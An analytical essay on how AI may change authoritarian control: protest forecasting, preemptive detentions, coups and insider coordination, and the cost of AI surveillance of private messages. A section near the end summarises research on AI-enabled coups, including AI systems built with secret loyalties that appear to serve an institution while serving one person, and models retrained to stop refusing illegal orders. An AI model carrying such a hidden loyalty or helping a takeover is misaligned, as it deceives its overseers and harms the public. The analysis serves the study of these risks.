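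Authorities can also know the date of a protest and still misjudge its size. French domestic intelligence predicted a far smaller mobilization than took place on the weekend of 17 October 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Après le 17 octobre, la Direction nationale du renseignement territorial* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron spoke afterwards of failures of anticipation and intelligence.

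### Whether private messages would end the surprise

Kuran argued that revolutions will keep surprising people because people hide their views and don't know what they themselves would do once others began to act. A government with access to private messages and conversations with AI assistants could uncover some of those hidden views, since someone who praises the government at work may tell a chatbot something quite different.

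It helps much less with the second, because people can't reveal what they don't know. For example, police who overheard Ayatollah Khomeini's private pessimism in the spring of 1978 would have been wrongly reassured.

Suppose a protest will set off a cascade if at least 50 people turn up on the first evening. A ruler has read every private message in the city and found 1,000 people who might go. None has decided yet, but he knows exactly how likely each is to go.

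| Chance that each person goes | Expected turnout | Chance that at least 50 turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | Less than 0.1% |
| 4.5% | 45 | About 24% |
| 6% | 60 | About 92% |

At 4.5 percent, even this ruler can't predict whether an uprising will begin. A video of police beating a student could also raise everyone's chance of joining from 3 to 6 percent in an evening, and the ruler couldn't have predicted that from last week's messages. The table assumes that people decide independently. If friends decide together, turnout is even harder to predict.

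Kuran is probably right that some surprise would remain. But the ruler would know whether his risk was negligible or one in four, which neither the Shah nor the CIA knew in 1977. That may be enough, because he can start making arrests whenever the risk becomes uncomfortable, without knowing whether the uprising would have happened.

No published study seems to have tested protest forecasts that use private messages or AI conversations. The nearest evidence is a study of public Twitter posts during Egypt's uprising, cited by Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti. Posts that explicitly mentioned future protests helped predict them, while the general volume of political talk did not. If plans are more informative than opinions, reading private conversations would help most when people discuss plans in them, but people who suspect that the police are reading can stop discussing their plans there.

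### Detentions before sensitive dates

Governments can plan much of their preventive repression around the calendar, because anniversaries and major political meetings can be focal points for protest. In *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, Truex (2019) argues that governments can anticipate these dates as easily as protesters can. Such events appear to account for more than 20 percent of the detentions of Chinese dissidents between 1998 and 2014. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and to rely less on formal criminal procedure, which suggests that the police wanted to remove people temporarily more than they wanted to convict them. Dissidents who choose a less obvious date have to agree on it in messages that the police might read.

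*Defending Stability under Threat*, a study of more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities, found fewer protests before and during nationally important events and interprets this as a sign of preemptive repression. Some people may also have stayed home because they expected harsher treatment on those dates, in which case the police didn't need to detain them.

### How helping challengers can bring repression forward

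If a new technology makes it easier to organize, a ruler has more reason to stop people before they do. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2021) models this as a game in which technology helps both the opposition to mobilize and the government to prevent protest. In the model, technological progress leads to more preemptive abuses and makes prevention more likely to succeed.

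A simplified example shows how this can happen even when the technology helps only the opposition. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and an opposition group has a 50 percent chance of getting organized. Preemptive arrests would reduce that chance to 20 percent, at a loss to him of 10. If the group organizes, it has a one in five chance of bringing him down. The arrests would therefore cut his risk of falling from 10 percent to 4 percent, which is worth only 6 to him, so he leaves the group alone.

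A new AI tool then doubles an organized group's chance of success. Arrests would now cut the ruler's risk of losing power from 20 percent to 8 percent. That reduction is worth 12 to him and the arrests cost 10, so he makes them. His risk is now lower than the 10 percent he faced before the tool, although the tool helped only his opponents. He is still worse off overall because he has to pay for the arrests. If AI also reduced their cost from 10 to 1, he would be slightly better off than before.

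The result depends on how well the arrests work. If they reduced the group's chance of getting organized only to 30 percent, they would be worth 8 to the ruler, which is less than they cost. He wouldn't make them, and the new tool would double his risk of losing power, from 10 to 20 percent. Whether easier organizing helps challengers may therefore depend on how early the police can find them.

### Agencies that profit from threats

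Rulers usually leave this work to specialized security agencies. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) distinguishes two ways agents can exploit their position. They can engage in "politics", using their influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler, or in "corruption", enriching themselves by other means.

Forecasting could make it easier for the agency that controls it to exaggerate a threat, get more money and influence, and then take credit when nothing happens. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence of a strong state. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model (*Strength in Numbers?*, 2024), security spending can rise while the capacity for repression falls if corruption and similar problems in the security services get worse.

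### Why acting on a forecast destroys the evidence

A ruler who suspects his agency of exaggerating can't check by counting how many of its forecasts came true because, as with flags on individuals, a false alarm looks the same in the records as a protest that the police prevented.

Suppose two agencies each warn of protests in ten towns, and the police arrest the likely organizers in all ten.

| | Protests that would have happened | Protests the arrests prevented | Protests on record |
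|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast, effective arrests | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Poor forecast, useless arrests | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Either way, the ruler sees protests in two of the ten towns. By the usual measure, both agencies have a precision of 20 percent, although the first agency's forecast was actually 80 percent accurate.

The records will also mislead any software trained on them. If the first agency retrains its model on the records from these ten towns, the model will learn that the warning signs were mostly harmless and stop flagging them. The police will then make fewer arrests, and the protests may return.

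The ruler could solve this with an experiment. He could tell the police to leave five of the ten towns alone, chosen at random, and expect about four protests in those towns if the forecast was good and one if it was poor. But he would have to let those protests happen, and one of them might spread. If he blames local officials for every protest, they would also have good reason to ignore the instruction. EMBERS was easier to evaluate, presumably because its warnings went to American analysts who did not police Caracas or São Paulo.

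Ritter and Conrad point out in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that governments and dissidents both act on what they expect the other to do. When governments repress preemptively, the amount of dissent that researchers can observe no longer meaningfully predicts repression, because a city without protests may be either contented or thoroughly policed.

### Conceding instead of arresting

Forecasts could also persuade rulers to give people what they want. Muthiah and colleagues argue that if a government responds to a grievance in time, protesters may cancel the protest or fewer may come. They add that theories of why dictatorships collapse instead of negotiating a transition tend to blame the dictator's lack of credible information about what citizens really think. Better forecasts might therefore encourage some peaceful transitions.

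Conceding before a protest starts is most plausible when the demand is small. A Brazilian official who had foreseen the protests of June 2013 would surely have advised against raising the transit fare by 20 centavos. Concession is much less plausible when people want the ruler to go, because he has little to offer that would satisfy them. A ruler who gives way whenever his software predicts trouble would also teach people that they can win concessions by planning a protest.

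Concessions don't always last. During Brazil's 2013 protests, President Dilma Rousseff proposed a plebiscite on political reform, which never took place. A forecast of protest could help a ruler time such promises to keep people at home, and the ruler could drop them once the danger had passed.

Rulers may also have warning of protests and still wait to respond. Freedom House documented 216 protests in China against the zero-covid policy in 2022. They grew more frequent over several months before peaking in late November. The authorities could have seen the trend well before then, but they gave in only after large crowds had protested.

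### What governments are known to use

Analysts in several branches of the US government used EMBERS, according to Muthiah and colleagues. Some asked for as many alerts as possible and filtered them by hand, while others wanted fewer, more reliable alerts about a single country. *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, October 2026) reported that police in France, also a democracy, were trying out AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots.

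Private firms also sell such forecasts. In late October 2026, the American company Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, a tool that analyses local data to estimate the risk of conflict and protest in a given country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). Buyers would need to see the forecasts scored against a simple baseline to know whether they are any good.

No dictatorship seems to have published accuracy scores for a system that forecasts protests. The timing of detentions in China is good evidence that the government represses people before they protest, but the police could have chosen the dates from a calendar, without a forecasting system.

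## Whether insiders can still coordinate against a dictator

Forecasts and detentions protect a ruler from crowds, but dictators have more often fallen to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could identify how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of the 303, more than two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

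Frantz and her co-authors found a smaller role for coups, but they counted regimes, while Svolik counted leaders. When Leonid Brezhnev ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, the dictatorship survived. Frantz and her co-authors also found that coups ended a much smaller share of dictatorships after 2000, so insiders were already becoming less dangerous to dictatorships before rulers had much AI.

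### How insiders hold a dictator to his promises

Few dictators control enough soldiers, money and officials to govern alone, so they promise their allies a share of power. No independent court can enforce these promises. Svolik argues that only the allies' threat to replace the dictator can enforce them, and that the threat works only if the allies notice when he breaks a promise and can act together.

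Suppose a dictator has promised his generals and ministers 50 from this year's oil revenue, but could keep it for himself. Losing power would cost him 400. He keeps the promise if

d × r × 400 > 50

where d is the chance that his allies notice the breach and agree that it is one, and r is the chance that they then manage to remove him.

| Situation | d | r | His expected loss from cheating | Does he pay? |
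|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies meet regularly and can plot | 90% | 50% | 180 | Yes |
| Allies rarely meet | 20% | 50% | 40 | No |
| Allies meet regularly but under close surveillance | 90% | 10% | 36 | No |

Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argued in 2013 that parties, legislatures and councils help dictatorships survive because they let allies see what the dictator is doing, which raises d. But such bodies stop working once the allies can no longer threaten him. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. A defence minister with his own troops can check the dictator, unlike a member of a powerless parliament. The political scientist Jack Paine points out that sharing power also makes it easier for insiders to rebel.

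China shows how insiders' checks on a dictator can fail. Svolik writes that its top decision-making bodies began to meet regularly and follow formal rules after the reforms of the 1980s. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that the government has since eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

A dictator can also take power from his allies gradually. If each attempt carries a 10 percent chance of a successful rebellion, he has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten attempts. If surveillance cuts the risk to 2 percent, his chance rises to 82 percent. In practice, each success makes the next attempt safer, until he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Such rulers usually lose power in ways other than a rebellion by their allies. A foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and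 Stalin died of a stroke.

### Why a ruler may want courtiers who can depose him

A ruler who keeps his supporters from talking to one another may find that nobody will support him. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) shows this with a model of an island whose ruler collects a steady revenue. Challengers arrive from time to time, and he needs captains to fight them. They risk their lives because he promises to pay them after the victory, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

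In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Competing leaders each end up with 30 captains, to whom they promise 75 of the 90. If a leader keeps this promise, his expected income has a present value of 100. If he breaks it, he keeps the full 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360 if the captains can only refuse to fight for him again, but he gets nothing if they can depose him at once.

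The captains foresee all this before they agree to fight. When rivals have 30 captains each, only a leader whose supporters could depose him can recruit anyone. If the captains can't communicate, a leader can also cheat a few of them without the others noticing, and he can't recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

By this reasoning, a ruler who uses AI to stop insiders from coordinating also makes his own promises less believable. A talented general might refuse to join him, or demand several years' pay in advance. This should worry a ruler with strong rivals, but one who expects no serious challenge needs captains less. Surveillance may also leave the court some of its power. Myerson notes that when one courtier is unexpectedly absent, the others can infer that something is wrong, and software that reads messages can't hide his absence from them.

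### Coups as a guess about who will win

Once a coup begins, officers may have only hours to choose a side. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) studies how they choose, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed backed the side they thought more likely to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers, and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

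A colonel who dislikes the plotters might value siding with the government at 1, for reasons of conscience, and ending up on the losing side, whichever it is, at −10. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, he expects 1 − 10p from staying loyal and −10(1 − p) from joining. Joining is better once p exceeds 0.55, compared with 0.5 if he had no preference between the sides, so his convictions hardly affect his choice.

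A minority can therefore win by making its victory look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". The plotters seize the main broadcaster and announce that most of the army has already joined them. If officers believe the announcement, they join too, which makes it true. A broadcast works well for this because every officer knows that the others are listening. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh drew heavily on Chwe's work on common knowledge.

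In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled their attack on the parliament.

Free riding is less of a problem for insiders than for citizens. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that because the winners purge the losers, undecided insiders hurry to take a side instead of leaving the risk to others.

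Singh's evidence has gaps. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that the statistical case rests on two patterns: coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and past successes are correlated with later ones. Senior officers may succeed more often because they can more easily convince others that they have won, but also because they command more troops. Orbach objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that loyalty mattered much more in earlier coups. In July 1944, for example, both sides in Germany assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. If the colonel valued loyalty at more than 10, he would not join even a coup that was certain to succeed.

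A single broadcast is also less decisive than it used to be. Turkish plotters took over a major television station in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. AI could let plotters forge a video of the chief of staff joining them, but the government could forge videos too, or dismiss a real one as fake. Officers who no longer trust what they see on television would probably rely more on the military's secure network, which would help whoever controls it.

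### What a protest tells the generals

A general who thinks the dictator is weak doesn't know whether other generals agree, and asking them could get him shot. In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014), Brett Casper and Scott Tyson model citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to stage a coup against the same leader. A large protest combines what many citizens know about the leader into one signal that all the elites see at once and can use to coordinate.

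Elites in the model "overreact" to the protest. A general may have private reports that the government is coping well, but he knows that every other general has seen the crowd and is considering how the rest will respond. He therefore gives the protest more weight than it deserves as evidence that the government is weak.

The model also predicts that protests do more to help elites coordinate where the media are free, and Casper and Tyson found that protests do have a stronger effect on coups in such countries. A collapsing economy, for example, may cause both protests and plots, so the link between the two may not be entirely causal. The stronger effect in countries with free media is better evidence for the theory, although these countries also differ from others in many other ways.

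Events in 1989 fit this account. Honecker's colleagues forced him out nine days after the decisive march in Leipzig, though he cited poor health as the reason. In Romania that December, a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. The army soon refused to keep using force, and Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days.

AI surveillance that keeps crowds small may prevent coups as well as uprisings, because generals never get the signal that a large crowd sends. If AI instead makes it easier for citizens to organize, it also helps insiders who would never march themselves.

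### Watching the inner circle

Plotters need allies, and each conversation with a possible ally may expose them. In the following example, each person a general approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. If the ruler has monitoring software, it has a separate 20 percent chance of detecting each approach.

| Allies the general needs | Monitoring software? | Chance that he recruits them undetected |
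|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 59% |
| 5 | Yes | 19% |
| 1 | Yes | 72% |

Monitoring makes a general's plot much riskier if it needs five allies, but a technology that reduced the number needed to one would more than offset the added risk.

False positives protect insiders from surveillance much less than they protect ordinary citizens. When a system with 99 percent accuracy looked for 100 organizers among a million people, only about one in a hundred of the people it flagged was an organizer. If the same system looks for five plotters among 200 senior officials, it flags all five and about two loyal officials. At 95 percent accuracy, it would still flag all five, plus about ten loyal officials.

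Police have few past plots on which to train a system, and generals know better than most people how state surveillance works. Mistakes are also more dangerous. In a version of the cut-off problem that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes, a low cut-off may mean arresting loyal commanders, and their colleagues will wonder who is next. Capozza's model implies that selective terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror brings it down. AI helps the ruler if it finds the real plotters, but a purge that looks random gives every insider a reason to act against the ruler before being arrested.

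Insiders may also act before the system is ready. If they think their chance of removing the ruler is 50 percent this year but only 10 percent once he can read all their messages, they have good reason to move now. A ruler could avoid provoking them by presenting the system as a tool against corruption or street protest.

Researchers cannot tell from the success rate of coups whether monitoring works. Capozza argues that about half of coups succeed because plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk. Plotters with as much to lose as to gain will act once they think their chance of success has reached 50 percent. If monitoring makes such opportunities rarer, plotters will attempt fewer coups, but those attempts may succeed as often as before.

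There is little direct evidence on whether digital monitoring of senior officials prevents coups, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested it. Research on how China's leaders use online complaints to judge local officials is a poor guide to whether they could detect a conspiracy of generals. The claim that monitoring will prevent coups therefore rests on models and on the general record of surveillance.

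If monitoring does work, a ruler becomes safer from his insiders but freer to break his promises to them. Officials who can't punish him together may have little choice but to obey a disastrous order. Such orders could eventually make an uprising more likely, but the ruler's colleagues could no longer remove him to calm protests, as Honecker's colleagues did.

### When fewer people have to agree

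A coup has always required soldiers to cooperate, or at least to stay in their barracks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this requirement. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 they thought it plausible that AI would reach this level within five or ten years.

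They describe three ways in which a small group could then take power. A head of state could have AI systems in the army and civil service obey him personally, so that he no longer needed to win over the people they replaced. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack military equipment.

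Automation could matter even if machines make up only part of the army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The regime-change game gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With officers as the population and a cost of attacking of 0.3, a regime falls if its strength is below 0.7. Suppose robots make up 40 percent of the armed forces and everybody knows whom they obey. If they always defend the ruler, only regimes with a strength below 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, will fall. If they always obey the plotters, the threshold rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.82.

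Secret loyalties would make an officer's choice harder, because he could misjudge which side was stronger. They would also leave the police fewer conspirators to find. According to Davidson and colleagues, a company today could hardly build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. But if AI systems did most of the development, a chief executive could order them to build one in, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Auditors might catch this, especially if their own tools were as capable as the company's.

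Anyone who still needs human allies for such a coup faces a severe form of Myerson's problem. Davidson and colleagues warn that the new ruler could later replace even his closest supporters with AI. Supporters who foresee this should doubt every promise he makes, and may refuse to help unless they control some of the machines. The danger is therefore greatest when one person needs no allies, which would take far more automation than any army has today.

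### Who controls the machines

Someone has to run a monitoring system, and that person is well placed to turn it against the ruler. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's chairman, helped lead the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had run Tunisia's national security service before he ousted the country's president in 1987. A ruler can divide the work among rival agencies so that no one official sees everything, but then no agency can easily connect the parts of a plot.

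Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a competent vizier, or chief minister, is also dangerous because he can better tell which of the ruler's enemies are worth joining. Suppose one plot in five would succeed with the vizier's help, and that he would gain 100 from joining a successful plot but lose 50 from joining a failed one. If he can't tell them apart, joining a plot is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 on average, so he stays loyal. If he can, he reports the four plots that would fail and joins the one that would succeed. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak dictators in particular prefer mediocre but loyal subordinates.

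AI might free a ruler from having to choose between competent and loyal advisers by giving him competent analysis from a system with no ambitions of its own. But if an adviser reads the analysis first, even a mediocre one will know which plots are worth joining. The ruler would have to use the system himself and be sure that nobody had altered it, which would be difficult because he depends on others to maintain it.

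The dictator would also still need people to act on what the AI system found, as Lian argues. An officer ordered to arrest a popular general has to guess whether his colleagues will obey their own orders, so making the arrests is a coordination problem too. Robots would remove this problem only if they could make the arrests.

AI systems could also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make military and government systems follow the law as well as their leaders' instructions, and they recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups. Soldiers who want to disobey must first learn whether others will, and they can be exposed by talking about it. Copies of the same model would probably all respond to an order in much the same way, so if the model refused an illegal order, the whole force could refuse at once without discussing it first. But if the model accepted the order,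 there might be nobody in the force who would hesitate to carry it out.

It may be unclear what an AI system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, and leaders could use AI to write legal arguments for a takeover. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They wrote these proposals for democracies, but an established autocrat can change the law, choose the supplier and have the AI retrained not to refuse his orders. His insiders could stop him only if they could still act together.

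## Whether rulers gain more from economies of scale

Even a ruler who needs few insiders has to watch and persuade a whole population, and working at that scale may be an advantage. An activity has economies of scale if it costs less per person, or works better, as it covers more people. If AI surveillance has economies of scale, a government could gain more from AI than a movement of a few thousand people, even if both used the same models.

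A large state can spread fixed costs over many people, combine more data to improve its predictions, and buy enough computing power to run more or better AI models. Each of these gains shrinks after a certain point.

### What it costs to read a million people's messages

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a government collects 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a million people, or 5 billion tokens in all. Reading them would cost $5,000 a day with a model priced at $1 per million tokens, and $500 with one priced at $0.10.

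Prices fell through that whole range in 2026. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens, while cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late October, the model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 per million tokens. A 50-token note on each person would add only $25 a day.

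A ruler can't count on OpenAI to sell him this service, but he can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Doubleword, a company that hosts such models, charges $0.05 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Flash if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. Prices can rise, though. DeepSeek once charged $0.14 for the same model on its own service, but its *Models & Pricing* later listed $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak times.

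The cost of human informers is harder to estimate. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of China's population, and most work without pay. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the Stasi had 189,000 informers in 1989, which would be a similar share of East Germany's population. Some Chinese neighbourhood volunteers who watch for strangers receive $50 to $80 a month, according to Sixth Tone's *Is China’s Grassroots Social Order Project Running Out of Money?*. The last row of the table assumes that 1 percent of the million people are informers paid at that rate.

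| Who does the watching | Cost per day for a million people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, at $0.05 per million tokens | $250 |
| GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 informers, at $50 to $80 a month | $16,000 to $26,000 |

Cheap models cost far less than the informers, but one of the best models costs more. A ruler could use GPT-6 Luna to read everything and Fable 5.2 to reread the most suspicious 1 percent, which would add only $400 a day. Even unpaid informers cost money, because officers have to manage them. About 12,000 Stasi officers ran 109,281 informers in 1988, or roughly nine each, according to Zwie-Gespräch (1994). At that rate, 10,000 informers need about 1,100 officers.

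Guarding people is more expensive still. The Associated Press (2012) reported that 14 to 50 people a day watched Yao Lifa, a Chinese schoolteacher who had campaigned for democratic elections. They earned $8 for a day shift and $16 for a night shift. If half of them worked nights, guarding Yao cost between $168 and $600 a day, about as much as it now costs to have a model read a million people's messages. Unlike a model, though, the guards could also keep Yao in a room.

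Officers also have to follow up on what the model flags, and a population ten times as large needs about ten times as many of them.

A strike committee that wants a model to read 200 letters can pay the same price per token as a ministry with a billion messages, so the ministry's larger volume does not by itself give it an economy of scale.

### Fixed costs and imported systems

Scale matters more for the work done before the model reads any messages. The government has to tap the networks, store the messages, connect its databases and train staff. Suppose this work costs $10 million a year regardless of population, and reading the messages at $0.10 per million tokens adds 18 cents per person.

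| People covered | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.18 |
| 10 million | $1.18 |
| 100 million | $0.28 |
| 1 billion | $0.19 |

Most of the saving comes at smaller populations. Growing from one million people to ten million saves $9 per person, while growing from 100 million to a billion saves 9 cents. On these numbers, China has almost no cost advantage over a country of 100 million. A movement of 5,000 people would have to pay $2,000 per member for a similar system. Propaganda can also have economies of scale, as in Edmond's model.

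Small states can share fixed costs by importing a system, as some African governments have done. If ten countries of a million people each buy the same system, the seller can charge each country about as much per person as it would charge a country of ten million. Foreign aid may sometimes cover part of the bill. Sinopsis' *Security Gates of China* describes a Chinese security-screening industry that depends on public money, low-wage labour, equipment exports and aid-financed projects.

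Pei thinks rulers who buy China's surveillance equipment get only part of what makes its system work. They can import the cameras, but not the Communist Party's reach into universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, which do much of the watching. Pei calculates that China would need some 8.5 million secret police to have as many per person as East Germany did, yet it has only about two million uniformed police. A ruler without a party like China's can't easily recruit millions of unpaid informants. Pei also points out that the equipment mostly records what people do in public.

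Pei gave this interview in February 2024, when it cost much more to have a model read private messages. Language models could now replace some of the informants' reports, which would make an imported system more useful to a weak state, but the state would still need officials to visit people and check where they are.

### Joining data sets

Adding more data of the same kind improves predictions less and less. When a prediction is wrong because there are too few examples, halving the error usually takes about four times as many. If the examples all have the same gaps, adding more may hardly help, as Yang found with censored posts on Weibo.

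Different kinds of data can be much more useful together, for the same reason that a second check on suspects works best with different evidence. Suppose the police are looking for 100 organizers in a city of a million. They have four lists: people whose phones were near a banned rally, people who bought spray paint, people who called a banned group, and people who withdrew a lot of cash. Each list contains 80 percent of the organizers and 1 percent of everyone else, and the lists are otherwise unrelated.

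| Number of lists a person must be on | Organizers found | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 64 | 100 |
| 3 | 51 | 1 |
| 4 | 41 | 0 |

Requiring people to appear on a second list removes almost 9,900 harmless people and loses only 16 organizers, while requiring a fourth removes one harmless person and loses ten organizers. The police could do better by weighing the lists against one another, but they would still gain less from each new list. Real lists also overlap for innocent reasons; a decorator with a shop beside the square, for example, might be on three of them.

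A movement can't do the same to the police, because it has no such records. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data.

Private companies can benefit from that data too. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether it helps Chinese firms develop more AI, using the same facial-recognition firms and government contracts as the later *AI-tocracy* study. A firm that works for the police can train its software on their video, and it gets more video where there are more cameras. The study therefore compared 387 firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person to 532 firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture below the median. Since both groups had police contracts, the comparison should separate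 the effect of the data from the effects of money or political connections.

Over three years, the contracts with more data led to 1.9 more commercial software products per firm than the contracts with less data, an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. They also led to 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9 percent. Before the contracts, the two groups of firms had been developing software at similar rates. Firms in the areas with more cameras were older and better funded, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

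This is good evidence that state data helps firms produce more software, and governments can buy that software. But police contracts seem to have helped even where cameras were scarce, since firms there released about 5.8 extra commercial products over the same three years. The study also counts products without measuring their accuracy, and it compares only two levels of data, so it can't show where the gains flatten.

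### One score for politics and everyday conduct

A government can also use combined data to make citizens punish one another. *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole 2021) models a state that gives each person a single public score for both political obedience and everyday conduct. Customers and employers care only about conduct, but they can't tell whether a bad score comes from cheating people or criticizing the government, so they think less of anyone who has one.

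In a 2019 draft, Tirole works out who gives in. In a society where people mostly deal with strangers, a person who dislikes obeying the government will still obey it and treat others well if

satisfaction from treating others well − effort + value of a good reputation ≥ dislike of obeying

Suppose a trader gets 3 in satisfaction from treating customers well, which takes effort worth 5, and a good reputation is worth 6 to her. If the score covers only how she treats customers, she treats them well, gains 4, and criticizes the government as she likes. If it also covers politics, she must obey the government to keep her reputation. Obeying reduces her gain by 3, but she still gains 1, so she obeys.

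Her brother is in the same position, except that he would lose 5 by obeying, so he keeps criticizing the government. Since he will have a bad score anyway, he also stops making an effort with his customers. The single score therefore reduces dissent but makes some people behave worse, and in Tirole's model only a sufficiently autocratic government chooses it.

Social credit scores could give rulers a powerful economy of scale. Prison becomes more expensive with each additional prisoner, while other citizens carry out much of the punishment for a low score. The government can also lower the scores of a dissident's friends so that they break off contact. This makes it harder for challengers to find allies, but it also destroys friendships and working relationships that have nothing to do with politics.

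For the method to work, the ruler has to keep out private ratings, because they would leave politics out and people would trust them more. If he uses the score only to take revenge on critics, people will ignore it, since they can no longer use it to judge whom to rely on. The method also works badly in close-knit communities, where people already know how their neighbours behave. Tirole called the draft an exercise in "(social) science fiction". The model explains how such a system could work, but does not show that any government has made one work.

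### More AI or better AI

Computing power lets a ruler run many copies of a model at once. Suppose each attempt to break into an activist's phone has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent with 100 attempts and more than 99 percent with 500, so another 500 would add almost nothing. But a government with thousands of targets can use the extra attempts on other people's phones, so it keeps benefiting from more computing power long after the gains for any one target level off.

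Paying for a better model has less predictable results. In *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, the software developer Willison (2026) follows prices alongside test results from the firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the firm's main index, but running its tests cost $13,129 with Fable, $5,324 with Astra and $2,407 with Argon. Fable cost more than five times as much as Argon for the same overall score, although it may do better on particular tasks.

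### Where size gets in the way

Large surveillance systems also have problems that small ones avoid. The number of false positives grows with the population even if the software's accuracy stays the same. Bad news also has to pass through more officials. If each of four levels of government passes on 90 percent of it, only about 66 percent reaches the capital. AI could help by letting central officials read the original reports, unless local officials have already falsified them.

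People who carry out surveillance may also want more people to watch. Yao heard that his school and the local education bureau were arguing over $48,000 for his surveillance. Acquaintances who worked in police stations elsewhere told him they would like to have someone like him to watch, because they would make more money. According to the Hoover Institution, Pei has said that Chinese police stations must recruit a set number of informants each year and that informants' pay depends on the value of what they report. A station with a quota may recruit people who know nothing, and informants have a reason to exaggerate.

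A surveillance system that works in quiet times may also fail when many people turn against the government at once. Two Chinese programmes monitor between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent to protest. Around sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target. At that ratio, watching ten million people would take 50 million watchers. Local governments pay for about 85 percent of China's domestic security, and they would have less money for it in a slump.

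### Good enough, or better than the other side

Challengers can now use models that are nearly as good as the best ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October, compared with 58 for the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights in November. Companies have since released stronger closed models, but being a few months behind makes little difference for tasks such as translating a committee's leaflet into four languages.

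Whether the remaining gap in capability matters depends on the task. Economists often model a contest by making each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the combined capability. A ruler with a capability of 10 then beats a challenger with 1 about 91 percent of the time. If AI makes both ten times as capable, the ruler still wins 91 percent of the time. But if a task requires a capability of 5 regardless of how capable the ruler is, the challenger can now do it and couldn't before.

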